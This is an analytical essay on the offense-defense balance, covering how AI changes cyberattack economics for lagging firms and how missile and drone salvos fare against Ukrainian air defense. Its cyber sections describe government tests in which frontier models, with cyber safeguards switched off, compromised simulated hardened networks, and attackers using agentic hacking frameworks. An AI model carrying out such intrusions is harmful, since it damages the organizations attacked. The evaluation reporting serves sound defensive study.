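*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* distinguishes leading-edge organizations, such as the largest technology companies, which take cyber risk seriously and can change their defenses quickly, from trailing-edge organizations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

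Neglecting security may have been reasonable for many of these companies. Until recently, most stages of an attack needed skilled people. There were far fewer of them than vulnerable companies, and some feared arrest, so attackers left many easy targets alone. A former head of the NCSC told Computer Weekly that companies generally try to behave rationally. Companies also avoid part of the cost of a breach, since they rarely have to compensate customers whose data they lose.

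The paper predicts that AI will change this calculation in two ways. It lowers the cost of each additional attack, so companies that were not worth attacking become worthwhile targets. It also lets attackers develop exploits sooner, so a lagging company that catches up with today's best practice may still be too slow. Many companies will probably raise their spending only after an attack, as they tend to do now.

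The main counterargument to the view that trailing-edge organizations face much more danger is that small companies benefit from other people's defenses. A company that uses Apple's devices or runs its services on Google's infrastructure gets much of its security from those companies. But many small companies also have their own software and network setups, which nobody else will protect. The view therefore seems right for firms with many old systems of their own, and less certain for a small office that does everything in a web browser.

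### When an attack is worth the cost

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* gives this reasoning a mathematical form. (A Stackelberg model is a game in which one side commits first and the other responds.) The defender chooses how fast it finds and neutralizes vulnerabilities, at rate m, and how fast it ends a break-in, at rate u. The attacker sees this and chooses its search effort, a. Each unit of effort costs c and finds the vulnerability at rate r. The attacker wins the race with probability

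ra / (ra + m).

If it wins, it keeps its access for an average time of 1/u, and each unit of time is worth v. Its expected gain is therefore v/u times the chance of winning. The first small amount of effort brings in vr/(mu) per unit, and each further unit brings in less. If the first unit isn't worth its cost, none is, so the attacker gives up when

m × u ≥ vr / c.

The right-hand side is the threshold for deterring an attack. Below it, the chance of a break-in is 1 minus the square root of mu divided by the threshold. The following figures use the paper's illustrative values (both of the defender's rates are 1, r is 1 and v is 4) and assume the defender changes nothing while attacking gets cheaper.

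| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Threshold | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 50 percent |
| 0.25 | 16 | 75 percent |
| 0.125 | 32 | 82 percent |

A company can therefore go from complete safety to probable compromise without any decline in its defenses. This is the trailing-edge argument in miniature.

The product m × u also shows what happens if AI speeds up only part of the defender's work. Suppose AI makes attackers' searches ten times as productive, which raises the threshold from 4 to 40. If defense doesn't improve, the chance of a break-in rises from 50 to 84 percent. If the defender finds and neutralizes vulnerabilities ten times as fast but responds to break-ins no faster, the chance stays at 50 percent. If it does both ten times as fast, the product is 100, which is above the threshold, so attacking is no longer worthwhile. Equal improvement therefore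 favors the defender here, but only if it extends to incident response, the slow, human work that worries Chismon.

Defenders may still decide not to pay for deterrence. In the paper's example, a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time. When the threshold is 4, paying for enough extra discovery to deter the attacker is worthwhile if each unit of discovery rate costs no more than 1. When the threshold is 40, the unit price has to be 0.1 or less. Attacks that become ten times cheaper therefore make deterrence a worse buy unless defensive tools also become ten times cheaper. (Very cheap incident response can make deterrence worthwhile too.)

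When attacks are very cheap, the best policy can be to accept more break-ins and end them sooner. In one example, a defender who can invest in both discovery and response puts all its extra money into response. Its systems are compromised for an average of 0.30 units of time per vulnerability, compared with 0.79 for a defender who can only improve discovery. This result assumes that harm grows with time, but an intruder who copies a customer database in ten minutes has done most of the damage before even a fast response begins.

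The paper also calculates how long repeated testing and repair takes to remove every flaw from an unchanging system. If the system has 1,000 flaws, each with at least a 5 percent chance of discovery in every round of testing, about 230 rounds are enough for 99 percent confidence that none remain. Ten times as many flaws would take only about 276 rounds. These figures assume that the defender repairs everything it finds and that later updates never undo a repair. If only a quarter of discoveries lead to a working repair, 1,000 flaws would take about 920 rounds. Failing to repair discovered flaws can therefore slow a defender far more than having ten times as many flaws.

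### Why a more capable system costs more to protect

Defenders who adopt AI also give attackers something new to break into. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend protecting it. More capable AI is more productive, but companies often get the most from it by giving it access to more data and permission to act on more systems. An intruder who takes it over can then do more damage.

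The chance of a breach is the amount of AI deployed divided by the sum of deployment and protection. The loss K from a breach of one unit of AI is its capability multiplied by a measure of how costly breaches are in that industry. If K is no more than 1, extra protection isn't worth buying. Above that, the company does best to spend √K − 1 on protection for each unit of AI it deploys, which is one unit of protection when K is 4 and two when K is 9.

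The illustrative figures in Choi's paper use IBM's average breach costs for 2024, which were $9.77 million in healthcare and $3.48 million in retail. The amounts below are in the model's own units.

| AI capability | Protection per unit deployed, healthcare | AI deployed, healthcare | AI deployed, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.17 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 1.34 | 3.63 |

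The healthcare company deploys less AI as capability rises from 1 to 2, because the extra cost of protection and expected breaches outweighs the extra productivity. Choi calls this a deployment paradox. At higher capability, the company deploys more again. The retailer, whose breaches are cheaper, deploys more at every step. A company may even refuse to upgrade to a clearly better system. In the paper's example, a bank does slightly better with a system of capability 0.5 than with one of capability 2.

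The paradox disappears if the company can limit a more capable system to the access the old one had. Surveys suggest that many companies do not set such limits. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found in 2026 that 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. The model assumes that access grows with capability, and Choi notes that the surveys do not show this.

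Choi's model concerns AI that a company uses for its ordinary business, but the argument seems to apply at least as strongly to AI that defends a network. An agent that repairs servers needs permission to change them, so limiting its access also limits its usefulness. Attackers mostly avoid this problem because their agents run on other people's systems. But the model doesn't include attackers who improve or choose how hard to try, so it can explain why defenders adopt AI cautiously but not how much they lose by doing so.

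### How fast attackers exploit and defenders patch

The gap between attackers and defenders is easiest to measure after a vulnerability becomes public, because both then know about it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. Mandiant's average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, which are a small minority.

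The consequences depend on how quickly an organization patches. The table gives the number of days between a working exploit and the repair.

| Time until attackers have an exploit | Exposure if the organization patches in 14 days | Exposure if it patches in 55 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | None | 34 days |
| 5 days | 9 days | 50 days |
| A few hours | About 14 days | About 55 days |

In RAND's 2017 study, skilled people needed roughly three weeks to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. A policy of patching within two weeks was good enough then, but it no longer is if attackers need only hours, as in the PaperCut campaign. An organization that takes 55 days to patch was already badly exposed, so faster exploits add relatively little to its risk. The main new danger it faces is that more attackers are able to try.

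By December 2026 the NCSC was advising organizations to address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. A company that needs a week to test an update would have to accept more of the outages Chismon describes or find a faster way to rule them out. Taking a system off the internet avoids this choice, and the NCSC recommends it for services that don't need to be there and for old systems that nobody can patch.

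### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in.

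According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI concluded that the newest models can compromise a simulated, hardened company network with no known way in.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organizations to reconsider their risks. But Haigh cautioned that AISI's test results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the test range did not perfectly replicate a live network.

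The most important limit concerns active defenders, meaning people or programs that watch for an intruder and respond. Haigh says the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. HeadTopics' *Cybersécurité IA*, a secondhand summary of a Belgian news report, says the simulation had no human defenders. The tests therefore measure how well AI gets past fixed protections. Testing the offense-defense balance would require a defending team, preferably one using the same AI.

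This limit is more reassuring for a bank whose staff monitor its network day and night than for a company with no monitoring, which is much closer to the test conditions. Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Record patching, and then more attacks

In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was the best evidence that defenders were keeping up, or even gaining, because if faster AI immediately favored attackers, successful attacks should have risen as soon as the models improved.

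The NCSC's annual figures fit that report. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. The previous year's review listed 1,727 reports, 429 cases needing support and 204 nationally significant ones. Serious cases fell while reports rose slightly, although the agency may have changed how it classifies them.

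Attackers may have adopted the new tools more slowly than software makers did. That seems to be part of the explanation, because the NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Organizations in several sectors described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", which let AI models operate ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and try again. Some attacks compromised systems or caused downtime.

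In late November a cyberattack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. Investigators had not finished, so this case is weaker evidence than the broader rise.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* found that the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that were not new, with tools that gave them nothing an ordinary attacker lacked. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC's annual figures show that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began with flaws in applications open to the internet, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in remote services.

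This pattern supports the account in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* better than it supports fears about newly discovered flaws. Record numbers of patches help only the organizations that install them, and no patch stops an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. The NCSC's November news release *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed, which agrees with Slayton's argument that much of the attackers' apparent advantage comes from badly managed systems. A few months of reports without published counts are too little to show how large the rise is or whether it will last.

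### Early access as a head start

If defenders are slower to use new tools, giving them earlier access could help make up for the delay. In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to several large technology companies and about 40 other organizations that maintain important software, instead of releasing it to the public. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. Mozilla's work on Firefox shows that early access can succeed for a software maker that is ready to act.

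How much a head start helps depends on how long it lasts and whether customers install updates. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that the new model can find, and its developer finds and repairs 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month. About 510 are left after three months and about 260 after six. If attackers get the same model at that point, a customer who has installed every update faces about 260 flaws. A customer who has installed none still faces all 1,000 and may be worse off than before, because attackers can learn from the repairs where the flaws were, as Rescorla warned.

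Giving software makers early access also creates work for the customers who install their fixes. Suppose a hospital can test and install 100 updates a month and usually gets 80. If its suppliers double their output to 160, the hospital falls behind by 60 a month and has 360 updates waiting after six months. Early access can therefore leave customers with a backlog unless they get help too.

The policy cannot last long, since another company may release a similar model with fewer restrictions. Large differences between successive models make a short head start more valuable. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A defender who gets the better model even a few months early may therefore find routes into its network that attackers' tools still miss.

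Choosing who gets access is harder. Large software makers are the natural choice because they can protect many people at once and act on what they find. But they are already at the leading edge, and the organizations that attackers exploited in the autumn needed something different. AISI and the NCSC have begun to describe what that might be. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* includes hardening systems among the ways defenders could use AI. For a lagging organization, this could mean a service that finds its forgotten servers and old passwords and, with its permission, fixes them. The service could use models that are already public, because the weaknesses are familiar.

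## Do larger numbers overwhelm a defense or complete it? Missiles and drones

A software maker can fix a flaw permanently, but an air defense has to stop each missile separately. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger numbers on both sides to help only the attacker in missile defense, but think they may eventually help the defender when swarms of drones fight each other. Russia's air war against Ukraine has produced several years of data on missiles and drones.

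### The salvo formula

Garfinkel and Dafoe take their formula from *Combat Modeling*, a 2009 textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. An attacker fires A missiles at a warship, and the defender fires D interceptors and divides them evenly, so each missile faces D/A interceptors. Each interceptor hits its own missile with probability P and cannot hit any other. A missile therefore gets past one interceptor with probability 1 − P, and past all of its interceptors with probability (1 − P) to the power D/A, if they miss independently. A missile that gets through hits the ship with probability Q. Adding this up over all the missiles gives the expected number of hits:

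E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 0.7, Q is 0.5 and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, each missile has a 9 percent chance of getting through.

| Missiles | Interceptors | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit | Chance of at least four hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.45 | 37 percent | Under 0.1 percent |
| 100 | 200 | 4.5 | 99 percent | 66 percent |

The defender stops 91 percent of the missiles in both cases, but the larger salvo scores ten times as many hits. At a fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles, hits grow in proportion to the size of the salvo, which is offensive scaling. (Garfinkel and Dafoe's printed formula for this case leaves out a division by the ratio, which does not affect the conclusion.)

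The effect of a larger salvo depends heavily on the target. If it takes four hits to sink the ship, the larger salvo turns a negligible risk into a probable loss. But against a country with thousands of targets, ten times as many missiles do ten times the damage, so each missile does no more damage than before.

The defender can still keep up if its numbers grow faster than the attacker's. To hold the expected hits at 0.45, it needs about 390 interceptors against 100 missiles, or nearly four per missile, and about 5,800 against 1,000 missiles. If its supply stays fixed at 100 interceptors, doubling the attack from 50 missiles to 100 raises the expected hits from 2.25 to 15.

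Decoys work the same way. Suppose ten real missiles arrive with ten decoys that look identical, and the defender has 20 interceptors. Each real missile now faces one interceptor instead of two, and expected hits rise from 0.45 to 1.5.

### Why a wall of interceptors is doubtful

In principle, a defender could fill the sky around the ship with so many interceptors that every incoming missile would hit one. The formula would then no longer apply, and the defender would have reached saturation, one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's four conditions for a defensive phase. They find this unlikely even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. A ship can also carry only a limited number of interceptors.

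Defending drones might do better because they can hover in one area, coordinate their movements and attack several drones in turn. To see why the last ability is so important, suppose only 50 attacking drones can approach a target at once and the rest must follow in later groups. Both sides have the same number of drones, and P and Q are still 0.7 and 0.5.

| Drones on each side | Expected hits if each defender works once | Expected hits if every defender can fight each group |
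|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 30 | 0.8 |

Single-use defenders can each engage only one attacker, so hits keep rising as both sides add drones. Reusable defenders that survive one group of attackers can all engage the next. With 200 drones on each side, every attacker faces four reusable defenders, and almost none gets through. With reusable defenders, hits therefore rise at first and then fall, a pattern called offensive-then-defensive scaling. It depends on the limit on how many attackers can approach at once.

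Most of the interceptor drones Ukraine uses today destroy themselves when they hit, so they belong in the middle column. Guns come closer to the last column because they can keep firing, and lasers would too. *The New Salvo War* (2025), a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends lasers because they can engage many targets without using up missiles.

Coordination also limits a defense. Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, a monthly report on the war, that it is not uncommon for up to 50 Russian drones to arrive within 30 seconds. If a human pilot has to steer each interceptor, the defense may run out of trained pilots before it runs out of interceptors.

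### Leaks, prices and stockpiles

A defense can fail by letting too many weapons through in one attack, spending more than the attacker, or running out of interceptors. It can avoid one of these failures and still suffer another. People who say that cheap drones overwhelm a defense often don't specify which failure they mean.

The salvo formula covers only the leaks from a single attack, while the exchange ratio compares the cost of stopping a weapon with the cost of the weapon. Published estimates put a Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia now builds as the Geran-2, at roughly 20,000 to 50,000 dollars. They put a Ukrainian interceptor drone at a few thousand dollars and a PAC-3, the American Patriot system's interceptor for ballistic missiles, at about 4 million dollars. According to *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026), Russia's new Banderol, a cross between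 a drone and a cruise missile, costs a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor. The table uses round figures from these ranges.

| Attacking weapon | Means of stopping it | Cost of stopping one | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed, 35,000 dollars | Three interceptor drones | 9,000 dollars | About 0.26 |
| Shahed, 35,000 dollars | One Patriot interceptor | 4 million dollars | About 114 |
| Banderol, 400,000 dollars | Two Patriot interceptors | 8 million dollars | 20 |

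The same Shahed can therefore be cheap or very expensive to shoot down. These figures leave out radars, crews and the drones that get through. They also leave out the value of the target, and a $4 million interceptor is well worth using if it saves a power station. A bad exchange ratio is a reason to find a cheaper weapon, but it doesn't mean the defender should let the drone through.

Even a rich defender can run out of interceptors because factories produce them slowly. Suppose a defender has 100 interceptors and faces ten missiles a night, with the same P and Q as before. If it fires two at each missile, it suffers an average of 0.45 hits a night for five nights, then five a night once it has no interceptors left. If it fires one at each missile, it suffers an average of 1.5 hits a night for all ten nights. Firing two is better against a single attack but worse over a long campaign, with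 about 27 hits over the ten nights compared with 15.

*Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol VIII* (Welsch, 2025) applies this to Europe, using estimates from the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann. European members of NATO could receive 400 to 500 Patriot interceptors a year at best. At two per target, these would stop 200 to 250 ballistic missiles, and the European SAMP/T system might stop another 50. Russia builds 840 to 1,040 Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles a year. Hoffmann concludes that Europe should rely more on threatening retaliation, because it cannot count on stopping the missiles.

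### What happened as Russia's salvos grew

By CSIS's count, the average large Russian attack grew from about 100 weapons in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* is the most direct test of whether size itself defeats a defense. Ukraine stopped 84.1 percent of all missiles and drones in the period it covers, September 2022 to October 2024. Except on days when Russia launched more than about 150 weapons, the number launched was only weakly related to the share that Ukraine stopped, and the type and speed of the weapons mattered more.

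This is good evidence that modest increases in numbers do not overwhelm a defense. But the data are daily totals, generally without launch times, so the 150 weapons may have arrived together or over many hours. CSIS also warns that the figures come from the Ukrainian military, which has reasons to exaggerate its success, and that some weapons counted as stopped went missing, probably because of electronic jamming.

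Larger attacks sometimes got a smaller share of their drones through than smaller ones did. In August 2025, Ukraine stopped about 94 percent of the drones in large attacks but often only 50 to 80 percent in smaller ones, depending on the region. Welsch takes this as a sign that some regions have weaker defenses than others. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, since large attacks may have been aimed at better-defended places.

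Changes over time are more informative. Welsch's reports for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, give these figures for long-range drones. (The last two figures in the final column follow from the others.)

| Month | Launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4,207 | 84 percent | 684 |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80 percent | 1,077 |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5 percent | 634 |
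| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1 percent | About 570 |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8 percent | About 640 |

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Russia launched 42 percent more drones, and 41 percent fewer got through. This is consistent with the salvo formula, which predicts more hits only if the ratio between the two sides stays the same. Ukraine's defense seems to have grown faster than Russia's attacks. To cut the share that gets through from 20 to 8.5 percent, a defender has to make about 1.5 times as many interception attempts on each drone if its interceptors are no better than before. With 42 percent more drones to stop, that means more than twice as many attempts in total.

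Welsch credits better coordination and new interceptor drones, which Ukraine had used more widely since the autumn. The gain may therefore have come partly from better interceptors and partly from more of them. He also finds that the drones that got through missed more often. They struck 458 places in May, compared with 979 in October, so Q had fallen as well.

Cheap interceptors can also reduce the cost of stopping each drone. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a finding by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, that Ukraine had changed its fighter tactics and armed other aircraft to make interception more affordable. Ukraine also uses guns, shoulder-fired missiles and other short-range weapons against slow drones, which saves expensive missiles for faster targets. The exchange ratio against Shaheds can therefore improve even in months when Ukraine does not stop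 a larger share of them.

### Faster drones

Russia responded in the summer of 2026 by launching fewer drones and replacing many of them with jet-powered models. Ukraine stopped a smaller share of the drones, even though it faced fewer of them. This is the clearest case in the data of a change in quality outweighing a change in quantity.

A defender gets fewer attempts to stop a faster drone. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026), the jet-powered drones fly at about 400 kilometers an hour, while a propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 185. If a crew detects a drone 40 kilometers away, the crew has 6 minutes to stop the fast one and 13 minutes to stop the slow one. Suppose each attempt takes 3 minutes and works half the time. The crew can then make two attempts on the fast drone, for a 75 percent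 chance of stopping it, and four on the slow drone, for a 94 percent chance.

The real figures are close to this. In October 2026, Ukraine stopped 66 percent of jet-powered Shaheds and 89 percent of conventional ones, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). In the week of November 22 to 28, it stopped 77.4 percent of the 1,126 jet-powered drones and 91 percent of the rest, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) calculates that 255 jet-powered drones and roughly 70 others got through. The rise from 66 to 77 percent for jet-powered drones may mean that Ukraine is adapting again, but one week is too short to be sure.

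These percentages depend on what counts as a drone. The October figures cover only Shahed-type attack drones, while the November total and Welsch's monthly figures include decoys, so comparing October 2026 with October 2025 would be misleading. In December 2025, 3,065 of the 5,131 drones Russia launched were attack drones, according to Anokhin (2026), *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Ukraine reported stopping 81 percent of the total, and Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* gives the number that got through as 987. If all 987 were attack drones, Ukraine stopped only 68 percent of the drones that could do serious damage.

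Welsch says his monthly missile counts differ from those of other researchers by less than 10 percent, and from CSIS's by only 1.6 percent over more than two years. Because Welsch and CSIS both rely on Ukrainian Air Force reports, their agreement shows that they copied and classified the reports consistently, but not whether the reports are accurate.

### Ballistic missiles and the supply of interceptors

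Ukraine has done far worse against ballistic missiles, which fall on their targets at several times the speed of sound. It reported stopping 44 percent in August 2025, and Daily Sabah (2025) puts the rate for October at about 15 percent. The rate averaged 37 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell to 17 percent in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) links the April drop to shortages of Patriot interceptors after heavy use in the war between the United States and Iran. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman quoted in 24tv.ua's *Знешкодили майже 5 тисяч безпілотників* (2026) said that the Patriot missiles spent in Iran could have lasted Ukraine for several years.

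The formula helps to separate a shortage of interceptors from a failure of the interceptors themselves. If each interceptor works 60 percent of the time, firing two at each missile stops 84 percent of missiles. The overall rate of 28 percent in July 2026 could then mean that Ukraine fired at only a third of the missiles. But Russia has also made its missiles descend more steeply, which makes each interceptor less likely to hit. The data do not show how much of the decline each cause explains.

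Even the basic numbers are in dispute. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (summer 2026) counts 167 ballistic missiles since January and says that Ukraine stopped 10.2 percent of them. Welsch's monthly average of 75 implies about 375 by the end of May alone. He includes missiles whose type is unclear in the reports, which may explain part of the gap. In both counts, most ballistic missiles get through, but the share that does is much less certain than it is for drones.

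Israel has had much more success, with a deeper stock of interceptors and direct help from its allies. In April 2024, Israel's military said that it and its partners had stopped 99 percent of the more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in one night. In June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles over 12 days, and Israel said it stopped 86 percent. These figures also come from one side, and Israel does not try to stop missiles heading for open ground, so the percentages depend on which missiles it counts. Press reports say that American forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors to help Israel in those 12 days, about a quarter of the American stock. They could not have continued at that rate for many weeks.

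Counting the weapons that get through can also give a misleading measure of success. In May 2026 fewer drones reached their targets than in April, but the explosives that got through rose from 44 to 60 tonnes because Russia used more heavy missiles. In July the total reached about 87 tonnes, and drones accounted for only 28 percent of the destruction. Russia launched 253 cruise missiles that month, up from 120 in May, and the share that Ukraine stopped fell from 78 to 68 percent. About twice as many cruise missiles were launched and about three times as many got through, which is worse for the defender than the formula predicts when both sides grow equally.

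### Do massed drones help the side holding ground?

Missile and drone attacks on cities do not capture territory. At the front, both armies use very large numbers of smaller drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine neutralized more than 43,000 of Russia's in October, but not how many Russia launched, so the figure can't be converted into a rate.

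CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (2026) describes an expanding zone near the front where drones are so dense that they can kill much of what moves. This should favor the side holding ground, because attackers have to move and defenders can stay hidden. CSIS's description of a stalemate on the ground in mid-2026 fits this. But defenders also need food, ammunition and replacements, which have to cross the same zone. Suppose a supply vehicle has a 5 percent chance of being hit on each kilometer. It then has a 77 percent chance of getting through 5 kilometers but only a 36 percent chance of getting through 20. A side whose drones reach farther than its opponent's can therefore cut off supplies to positions it could not take by assault.

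Welsch credits Ukraine's lead in drone technology with local territorial gains in 2026, which suggests that drones can also help an army advance if they are better than the enemy's. The evidence is thin, because Ukraine's tactics and Russia's exhaustion may also have contributed, and because Biddle finds that results varied widely while both armies had similar weapons. Most plausibly, drones favor the defender when the two sides are about equal in numbers and skill, and otherwise favor whichever side has a clear lead.

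In attacks on infrastructure, holding or gaining ground matters less than how fast the defender repairs the damage. Suppose ten drones a month each destroy a transformer. If crews repair a fifth of the broken transformers every month, about 50 are out of service in the long run. If they repair only a twentieth, about 200 are. A country that stops 90 percent of drones can therefore still lose its electricity. Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said in the summer of 2026 that the country could generate about 12 gigawatts, compared with 54.5 before 2014. Some of that loss comes from plants that Russia occupies, but much of it from years of strikes that each did limited damage.

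Concentrated targets are especially exposed. Roughly 90 percent of Ukraine's grain and oilseed exports pass through the ports of the Odesa region, so Russia can aim many weapons at a few sites, much as in the warship example. It hit 67 port facilities in July 2026. Ukraine spread out its many small arms factories and command posts early in the war, and Welsch says this is one reason Russia's strikes have had little effect on them.

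Ukraine's drones pose the opposite problem for Russia, which has far more territory to protect. Its size once exhausted invading armies, but now leaves it with more refineries, depots and warehouses than it can guard. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), a Russian newspaper's tally of Defense Ministry reports, counts 15,800 Ukrainian drones shot down in November and more than 122,000 since January. These figures include only the drones Russia claims to have stopped, so they don't show what share got through. Ukraine's security service claimed at least 100 hits on especially valuable targets in about 40 days of the summer.
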